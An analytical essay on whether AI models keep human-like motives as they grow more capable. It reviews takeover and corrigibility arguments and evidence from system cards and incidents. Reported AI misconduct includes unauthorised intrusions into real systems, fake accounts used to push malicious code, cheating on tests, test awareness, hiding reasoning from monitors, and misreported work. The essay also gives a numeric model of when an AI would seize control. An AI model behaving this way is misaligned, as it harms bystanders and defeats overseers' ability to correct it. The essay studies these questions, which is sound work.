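Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Its central claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), reconstructs the main argument roughly as follows:

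1. Current techniques will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What an AI with such drives most wants is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI with such drives could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if people build a superintelligence this way, it will take over and make the world almost worthless.

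Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim about strange drives in an online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They compare training to evolution. Our ancestors' drives led them to have plenty of children, until people invented birth control and could satisfy those drives without having any. An AI's drives might similarly produce helpful behaviour only under familiar conditions. One of their examples is ChatGPT, which has fed some users' delusions in long conversations, although it will say that doing so is harmful when asked. They conclude that an AI can know what kindness requires without being kind, though they allow that ChatGPT may just lose track of this knowledge hours into a conversation. They don't find its usual politeness reassuring, because developers train it to be polite, and a model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming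 one. Soares also told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI which mostly does what people want in training might not do so at all once it is smarter.

Carlsmith thinks the comparison with evolution misses an important difference. Evolution couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean during pretraining, so those concepts are available when later training shapes its goals. Models' good behaviour has also carried over fairly well to new situations, and he argues that anyone who counts an AI's failures as evidence should count its successes too.

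A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that the successes are weak evidence, since an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well for as long as it couldn't escape human control. That seems right about ordinary good behaviour, which both theories predict, but misbehaviour may be more informative. Carlsmith notes that when models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they were mostly pursuing goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or staying harmless. He had not seen a model go rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. He still finds it plausible that models' underlying motives are alien, and he assumes this for the rest of his argument.

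### How fragile values are

An AI with some human-like values could still create a terrible world. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. An AI that cared only slightly about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might also permanently hold people to the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them.

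Another supplement, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, gives a more technical reason, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A system that optimises for some variables and ignores others will often push the ignored ones to extreme values. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among ten things that people value, but its objective leaves out one of them. It gives that one nothing and the others about 11 units each. How bad this is depends on how the ten things combine. If each is worth the square root of its resources and the total is their sum, the total falls from 31.6 under an equal split to 30.0, a loss of 5%. If the total is their product, it falls to zero.

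So strong optimisation alone doesn't make values fragile. The missing value must also be one that the others are worth little without, as novelty arguably is. According to a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky no longer relies much on cases where an AI has almost all human values. He thinks current technology is too crude to get that close, and that what an AI most wanted would be very far from what its developers hoped.

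In an earlier essay, Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for fragility sets no lower limit on how small a difference in values can be disastrous, so it seems to apply to other people as well as AIs. Some of his friends would be content with a future in which everyone lives in experience machines, which provide wonderful experiences without contact with reality. Yudkowsky has used that future as an example of one that has lost nearly all its value. By the same reasoning, someone whose values shifted slightly after reading a book could no longer trust their future self with the universe. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than an AI with random goals. That suggests the argument proves too much, although people are also much more similar to one another than to an AI.

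### An AI that lets people correct it

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes two ways to succeed at alignment. Developers can build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, which pursues its own goals without accepting human correction but is so good that nobody would ever want to stop it. Or they can build what he calls a corrigible AI, which follows instructions and lets people stop and redirect it if it goes wrong, even if its own values are imperfect.

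Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that a sovereign AI's values would have to be almost exactly right. He adds that even a sovereign AI with perfect values would probably take over, because leaving quarrelsome, fallible people in charge would be a worse way to achieve what it wanted. He doesn't think developers should try to build such an AI, and he isn't sure that a perfectly benevolent dictator would be ideal.

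A corrigible AI has to refuse certain actions rather than steer the whole future towards the right outcome. Carlsmith compares it to a person who asks whether a statement would be a lie and, if so, won't say it, even if telling the truth now will lead to five lies later. In the same way, a corrigible AI would ask whether an action follows its instructions, and would carry them out even if that led to its being switched off. It wouldn't try to maximise its obedience over its lifetime, a goal that might give it a reason to resist shutdown.

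He thinks an AI can do this with somewhat inhuman concepts. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less accurate concept of a cat than creating the most catlike image possible. So "schmonesty", his name for a slightly inhuman idea of honesty, could be enough to make an AI refuse dangerous actions.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that is never satisfied, and so will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that wanting control isn't enough to make an AI try to seize it. Whether it tries also depends on how satisfied it is with its best obedient option, how much it fears failure, and how averse it is to the act itself.

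Some made-up numbers show how these interact. Suppose an AI values control at 10 points more than obedience, would lose 5 points if it tried and failed, and puts a cost of 4 points on the act of betrayal. With a 30% chance of success, an attempt is worth

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 − 4 = −4.5

so the AI obeys. With a 99.9% chance, the attempt is worth about +6. Fear of failure has almost disappeared, and the AI's aversion to betrayal is too weak on its own. If that aversion were 12 points instead of 4, the AI would refuse even when certain to succeed. Carlsmith's argument therefore works best for AIs of intermediate ability, which people can still partly contain. For an AI that could take over easily, nearly everything depends on the aversion.

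### Ways that refusal could fail

Carlsmith concedes that an aversion to lying could fail in several ways. An AI that won't lie might find a way to take power without lying, a problem researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. It could also build a second AI to lie for it. Giving the AI perfectly human scruples wouldn't solve this, because someone with enough options can often find a harmful plan that breaks none of their rules. Nor would making the aversion infinite, since the AI might then do little except reduce the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie. He therefore expects the aversion to need a finite weight, which a large enough temptation could outweigh.

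These problems weaken the comparison with photographs. Ordinary photos are not chosen to fool a network, but an AI with a strong long-term goal would look for actions that its scruples fail to rule out. The Go program KataGo may be a better comparison, because its judgement seemed superhuman until researchers trained an opponent to find its mistakes.

Some researchers hoped that an AI would accept correction if it was uncertain about what people wanted. Alexander illustrates a problem with this idea by imagining an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. As long as it doesn't know the colour, it has a reason to let people shut it down. Once it asks them and learns that the answer is red, it no longer has that reason and starts making red paperclips.

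Alien motives also make testing harder. Unlike an image classifier, an AI that wants power later has a reason to behave well while people are testing it. Carlsmith accepts that, even without such deception, people will find it harder to predict how an unfamiliar kind of mind will apply its concepts in a new case.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect new cases to arise constantly, because a superintelligence would have options that no human or AI has ever had. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid a sudden shift to such options. They could increase an AI's ability only in settings where it has no chance of taking over, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more important work. They could also check a random sample of its real tasks, so the AI couldn't tell which ones they would check. This plan assumes that people, with help from other AIs, can judge superhuman work well enough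 to train on it.

In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that corrigibility, or accepting correction, doesn't fit naturally with being good at solving problems. In their view, developers would have to make the AI suspend its usual problem-solving whenever people tried to correct it, and such exceptions are fragile. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere couldn't define corrigible behaviour cleanly even for toy models. Carlsmith thinks much of that work was too narrow, because it studied agents that maximise one fixed measure of value over time. He would like to see an argument that slightly wrong corrigibility leads to catastrophe, comparable to the one about slightly wrong values, but he doesn't think anyone has made one.

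Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay prefers this approach because an AI that wants above all to keep people in control has no other ambition that its scruples would need to restrain. Harms told Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that almost nobody had tested the idea. He largely agrees with the book that disaster is the default outcome.

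Despite his disagreements with the book, Carlsmith calls relying on powerful AIs with alien motives extremely scary. He hopes that moderately capable AIs will follow instructions about as reliably as current ones do, and will help researchers find a better way to build later AIs.

### Which human motives survive a large gap in power

More human-like motives might not make an AI safer. People generally resist being killed or brainwashed, so an AI that took after them closely would also resist shutdown and retraining. Dearnaley's *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* makes a broader objection, which is that people are often allied with one another but almost never aligned. The difference lies in the ratio

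k = (how much an agent cares about you) / (how much it cares about itself)

Friends, relatives and well-paid employees are allied with you, but they usually care about you at most about as much as they care about themselves. An aligned agent cares about itself only as a means of helping you. Dearnaley compares it to a space probe on a one-way mission, which nobody thinks of as making a sacrifice. Stalin had ordinary human wants and needs, but this didn't align him with the people he ruled.

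Alliances between people of similar power work partly because nobody gains much by breaking them. Suppose an agent harms you whenever its gain exceeds k times your loss. If k is one half, the agent won't gain 10 by an act that makes you lose 30, because half of 30 is 15. But it will act if greater power lets it gain 1,000 from the same act. For you to stay safe as the agent's potential gains grow, k has to grow too.

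Dearnaley asks which of the motives that keep people decent would still work on a superintelligence. Fear of punishment works only if somebody can catch the offender. Shame has much the same weakness, since a superintelligence could easily persuade people that it was doing a good job. Both could still work among superintelligences of similar ability, but only if most of them were already trustworthy for some other reason. Salaries and friendship would work only if people had something to offer a superintelligence in return, and they would have very little.

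A sense of duty might survive if the AI felt it belonged to the community. But the kind of duty that makes a soldier fall on a grenade motivates people more in emergencies than in everyday life.

Parental love looks the most promising, because parents love infants who can neither repay nor punish them. But people who love their pets still neuter them and breed them for looks, sometimes harming the animals' health. Dearnaley concludes that love would have to come with real selflessness, which is rare in people. It is also hard to request from a language model. Many people act selflessly to win approval and try hard to look sincere, so a model asked for a selfless character may well portray one of them. He thinks fiction about selfless AIs could provide better examples.

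### Building in human social drives

Byrnes considers a future AI that learns as the brain does and wouldn't have the imitation that he thinks keeps today's language models decent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he assumes that such an AI would be ruthless by default, and asks whether programmers could make it kinder by adapting human social drives. He would use two of them:

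- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that people one admires think well of one.

He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. Sympathy wouldn't be enough without a desire for approval, because an AI that cared only about people's feelings might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward could prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes and following their norms. But it could also produce an AI that brainwashes people into admiring it.

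Byrnes considers whether decency depends on a chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed, but a superintelligence could be certain that nobody would find out. However, he readily disagrees with people in public when he knows they will think less of him for it, so his honesty seems to come more from pride in being truthful than from fear of disapproval. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader whose power was far from absolute is weak evidence, particularly compared with Dearnaley's examples of autocrats. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme gap in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

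Byrnes illustrates this with a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur, either because people he admires care about wine or because he loves wine himself and comes to admire others who know about it. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI's honesty. An AI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things might come to take pride in telling people the truth. He expects that an AI that started from a wish for approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, since people react to how honest it seems. He is still unsure how the second route works in the brain, and he worries that such a convoluted arrangement might not last once an AI has far more power than people and can modify itself.

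## What tests of current frontier models show

AI companies publish test results with each major model, usually in a system card. If human-like dispositions weaken as ability grows, later models should do worse on tests of honesty and restraint, particularly where misconduct would help the model succeed. If the dispositions persist, results should stay level or improve, and models should behave much the same whether or not anyone can check their work. Most published scores have improved, but there could be other explanations for this than persistent dispositions.

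### Successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic measures how often its models take destructive actions while pursuing a task, such as deleting data that someone still needs. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the rate fell from 25% two generations earlier to 0.8%. Resistance to misuse more than doubled. Attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads went from succeeding about 20% of the time to almost never. The model's conduct improved as its ability grew, with Anthropic reporting a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6.

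This is some evidence against the idea that greater ability quickly destroys good conduct. But developers also improve their alignment training between models, as Anthropic did after its blackmail tests, so the published rates reflect both changes. Suppose greater ability makes a model 1.5 times as likely to take a destructive action, while better training makes it five times less likely. The measured rate would fall by 70%, which would hide the harmful effect of greater ability. To separate the effects, a company would have to give the same alignment training to models of different ability.

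The improvement hasn't been steady, either. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was the most capable model Anthropic had trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards, reports that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than every other earlier Claude. Some of its responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of previous models.

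Anthropic's overall score for misaligned behaviour also combines two very different failures: deception by the model and cooperation with users who want to misuse it. If a model deceived people more often but refused more harmful requests, its score could stay the same, even though the increase in deception would matter far more for whether its honesty had persisted.

A lower rate of destructive actions doesn't always mean less danger. *Section 4a*, another page of the online summary, quotes Anthropic calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and also the one that probably poses its greatest alignment-related risk. A drop from 25% to 0.8% is a 31-fold improvement, but if people gave the newer model 100 times as much work, it would take about three times as many destructive actions in total. A more capable model can also do more damage with each one.

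OpenAI reported a similar improvement in its GPT-5 system card of August 2025. On its test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI also found deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for o3.

OpenAI has since added two behaviours to its deception tests for GPT-5.4, after finding them in GPT-5.1. These are asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The tests are now more complete, but the overall results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 are no longer directly comparable. Developers can also train a model out of any habit they have identified, so its score on known kinds of deception could fall to zero while an unknown kind spread unnoticed. Nobody who based a list of deceptions on human liars, for example, would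 have thought to include the calculator trick.

### When tests reached real people

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

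A model as restrained as a decent security tester could still break into a real system if it believed the system was a practice target. It would be more worrying if the model noticed signs that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

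Finding such incidents is hard. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is not a rate of misconduct, because the model presumably had no way to reach an outside system in most of the transcripts.

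The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

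Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for this task could be from about 11% to 35%. The model also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's generally available models have. Still, the result suggests that a model that rarely misbehaves on standard tests can misbehave often in a situation unlike those tests.

People often invent other people to win someone's trust, and swindlers have used accomplices for centuries, so the method probably came from humans. But the model did not show the restraint of an ordinary security professional, who would have stopped at the edge of the simulated network or asked for permission. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity suggests that the model is aware of overstepping when it takes reckless actions for a user. Like o3, which broke its promises, Mythos 5 seems to have kept the human concept of overstepping without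 enough of the reluctance that usually goes with it.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In the *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

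### Models that recognise tests

Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness that someone was testing them. A simple formula shows how much awareness could matter. If a model recognises a fraction a of its tests, then

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

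Suppose a model misbehaves 0.5% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8.1%. If a later model has the same dispositions but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is about 1.5%.

Researchers can try to tell the two explanations apart by suppressing the internal activity that represents test awareness. If a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, and not because its character had improved, it should then behave worse. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose somewhat but generally stayed at or below the level of earlier models. This suggests that the model had improved, but by less than the ordinary tests indicated. However, suppressing one pattern of activity may leave the model other ways to recognise a test.

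Anthropic also found significant test awareness in Mythos 5, which the model didn't always mention in its reasoning. Awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in ordinary use. That difference is good news, but it also makes graded tests an imperfect guide to how the model treats real users. The model's written reasoning is denser and has more jargon than that of earlier models, which makes it harder for people to tell what it has noticed.

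The same problem is more acute with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026 and called the world's most intelligent and aligned model. The news site Transformer, citing the system card, reports that Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models, can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and is remarkably aware of being tested. These abilities don't show that Astra is hiding anything, but they make its good behaviour and readable reasoning weaker evidence of good character than they were for its predecessors.

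Rare misconduct would be hard to rule out even if models never recognised tests. A model that passes all n of its independent tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a thousand passed tests, the rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a day for a model that handles ten million tasks daily.

### Anthropic's argument for low risk

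Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines the company's evidence into a single argument that treats known and unknown misalignment separately. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive very unlikely, but thinks safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that it doesn't exist.

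Anthropic supports that claim partly by pointing to its experience with earlier models. This inference is reasonable only if dispositions carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. In its list of limitations, the company acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld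 from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR agreed that the risk was low because the models had limited ability. This provides almost no evidence about their dispositions, since a weak model with terrible motives could receive the same rating. The judgement also has to weaken as models become more capable, whereas the risk could stay low if it were low because of good dispositions.

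METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of Anthropic's previous risk report, the part about AI that automates research. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence indicated that the model couldn't do the work, but it found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

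Measurements of a model's ability can depend on its behavior. When METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the result depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate roughly tenfold, to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out discarded data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. So an argument that a model is safe because it can't do much may assume that the model is honest enough for tests to measure its ability.

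### Preferences and honesty in larger models

Researchers outside the companies have compared many models at once, which makes it easier to look for trends with size. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent preferences. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two outcomes, then fitted a value μ and an uncertainty σ to each outcome so that

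P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A is worth one unit more than B and each σ² is one half, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more the model acts as if it had a single scale of value.

The formula fitted more capable models better. These models also rarely had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), which random choices would produce in a quarter of triples. However, people wouldn't endorse all of the models' preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models were also less willing to have their values changed.

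As models grew, their preferences clearly became more consistent, but they did not clearly become easier for people to accept, as they should have if the models were simply coming closer to human values. But a forced choice can make a slight association look like a value, since a model with no view still has to pick something. An odd preference about nationalities could even come from human text, as the paperclip goal did. The resistance to change is harder to dismiss, although saying that one would rather keep one's values is something a human would also say, and it is very different from fighting the people who want to correct them.

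The MASK benchmark (Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge. It first uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. For example, a prompt might make the model a company's publicist and have a journalist ask about an embarrassing fact. A false answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's answers without pressure, so ignorance isn't mistaken for dishonesty, or better knowledge for greater honesty.

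Models trained with more computing power knew more but weren't more honest; if anything, they lied slightly more. This is what one might expect if models learn how honest to be under pressure from human writing, where publicists often protect their employers. The models seem to be copying a character who was never very honest, rather than losing honesty they had inherited. Greater ability evidently doesn't correct this without further training. Anthropic still used the MASK benchmark to test Mythos 5, but it has been public since early 2025, so newer models may have been trained on text about it.

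### Wrong goals or incoherent mistakes

A capable model could fail because it steadily pursues the wrong goal or because it behaves erratically. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by giving models the same task many times. They divided the average error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

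incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its answers average 10, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. A model with the strange but stable drives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect should err more like the first model than the second.

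Errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Near the limit of their ability, models therefore failed more like a confused person than an agent pursuing a hidden goal.

This is moderately reassuring about failures on today's hardest tasks. But hard tasks become easy as models improve, and larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks. The method also requires tasks that researchers can repeat and for which they know what a good result looks like, so it can't detect a goal that a model acts on only when it gets an unusual opportunity. A reward-seeking model might have no measurable bias on a task with an accurate grader.

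### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Tests of behaviour can't easily distinguish a human-like disposition from a good imitation. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Anthropic researchers instead examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the patterns of activity that went with each emotion. Similar emotions had similar patterns. As in human psychology, the patterns differed mainly by how pleasant and how intense the emotion was.

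The patterns also affected what Claude did. In a version of the blackmail test, an early snapshot of the model blackmailed someone 22% of the time. Strengthening the desperation pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the calm pattern lowered it. Strengthening the desperation pattern also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly, sometimes without any emotion showing in its writing.

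The experiment supports the view that some human-like mechanisms survive post-training and influence the assistant's own decisions. A model that had learned about emotions only to predict people would still need these emotion patterns to understand a frightened user, but there would be no particular reason for desperation to make the model itself cut corners. The experiment doesn't show that Claude feels anything, and the mechanisms aren't necessarily safe, since desperate people do things they would otherwise refuse to do. Anthropic has since used emotion probes on Mythos 5 in interviews about the model's circumstances. Repeating the blackmail and cheating experiments on each new model would show whether the link from emotion to action weakens with more reinforcement learning.

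### Reports on work at or beyond expert level

Honesty matters most when a model knows more about the work than the person reading its report. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

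AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related test. Agents had six days and a budget of thousands of dollars to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. People who have spent months on a question are good judges of expert-level work on it, because they are hard to impress with a confident summary. However, few such people exist for any question, and none exist for a question that nobody has worked on yet.

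Models can misreport even simple facts about their own work. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic lists cases in which the model:

- reported a software release as healthy without checking it properly
- said it had tested some work from end to end when it had not
- announced a security problem based on a test it never ran
- tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review

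Anthropic picked these as examples of how the model falls short of human researchers, so they aren't evidence of how often such things happen. The attempt to avoid a review is the most serious, because the false claim had an obvious purpose.

The later Mythos 5.2 has a milder version of the problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on a trial in which teams of specialists used the model for biological research. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it, and most participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed. But the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

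Human researchers also oversell their findings, and the papers and grant applications in a model's training text are full of claims to novelty. So overstatement by itself isn't a sign that human-like dispositions have disappeared. Where a model overstates would be more informative. An enthusiastic scientist tends to overrate an idea everywhere, even in private notes, while a model that seeks reward should be accurate about anything the grader can check and exaggerate the rest. Researchers could test for this difference by giving a model the same research task several times and changing only which claims it expects someone to verify.

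Mathematics is a poor place to look for this difference. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check such a proof, so the model's honesty has little effect on the result and shows more in how the model describes its work.

Long software projects leave more room for misconduct. METR's June 2026 progress report notes that agents can recreate complex programs without access to the original code, a task that would take people weeks (METR, 2026). The report charts incidents of bad behaviour on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and how deceptive it was. The distinction is useful because an agent that exceeds its instructions and openly reports it is like an overzealous colleague, whom people can correct. An agent that hides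 a small shortcut may cause less damage today, but people have less chance to notice when its conduct gets worse.

### Mathematical skill and power over people

None of these tests gives a model great power. A model gains nothing by mistreating anyone when it proves a theorem, so even a brilliant proof can't show whether the model would stay kind or honest if it had a real opportunity to take control. The tests also can't answer Dearnaley's question of how an agent behaves once it no longer needs other people, because today's models still depend on people for their computers, access and tasks.

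Some abilities that could give a model power are advancing faster than others. OpenAI treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in improving AI (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). As for persuasion, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer, which takes no superhuman insight into people.

If good dispositions persist under power, a model should behave the same way when it believes that it could succeed and that nobody could stop it. Researchers can't safely give a model that opportunity, so they simulate it, but models are getting better at recognising simulations. The AISI tests gave Mythos 5 access to the real internet, which exposed strangers to what it did. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, which protects bystanders but may make the tests easier for a model to recognise.
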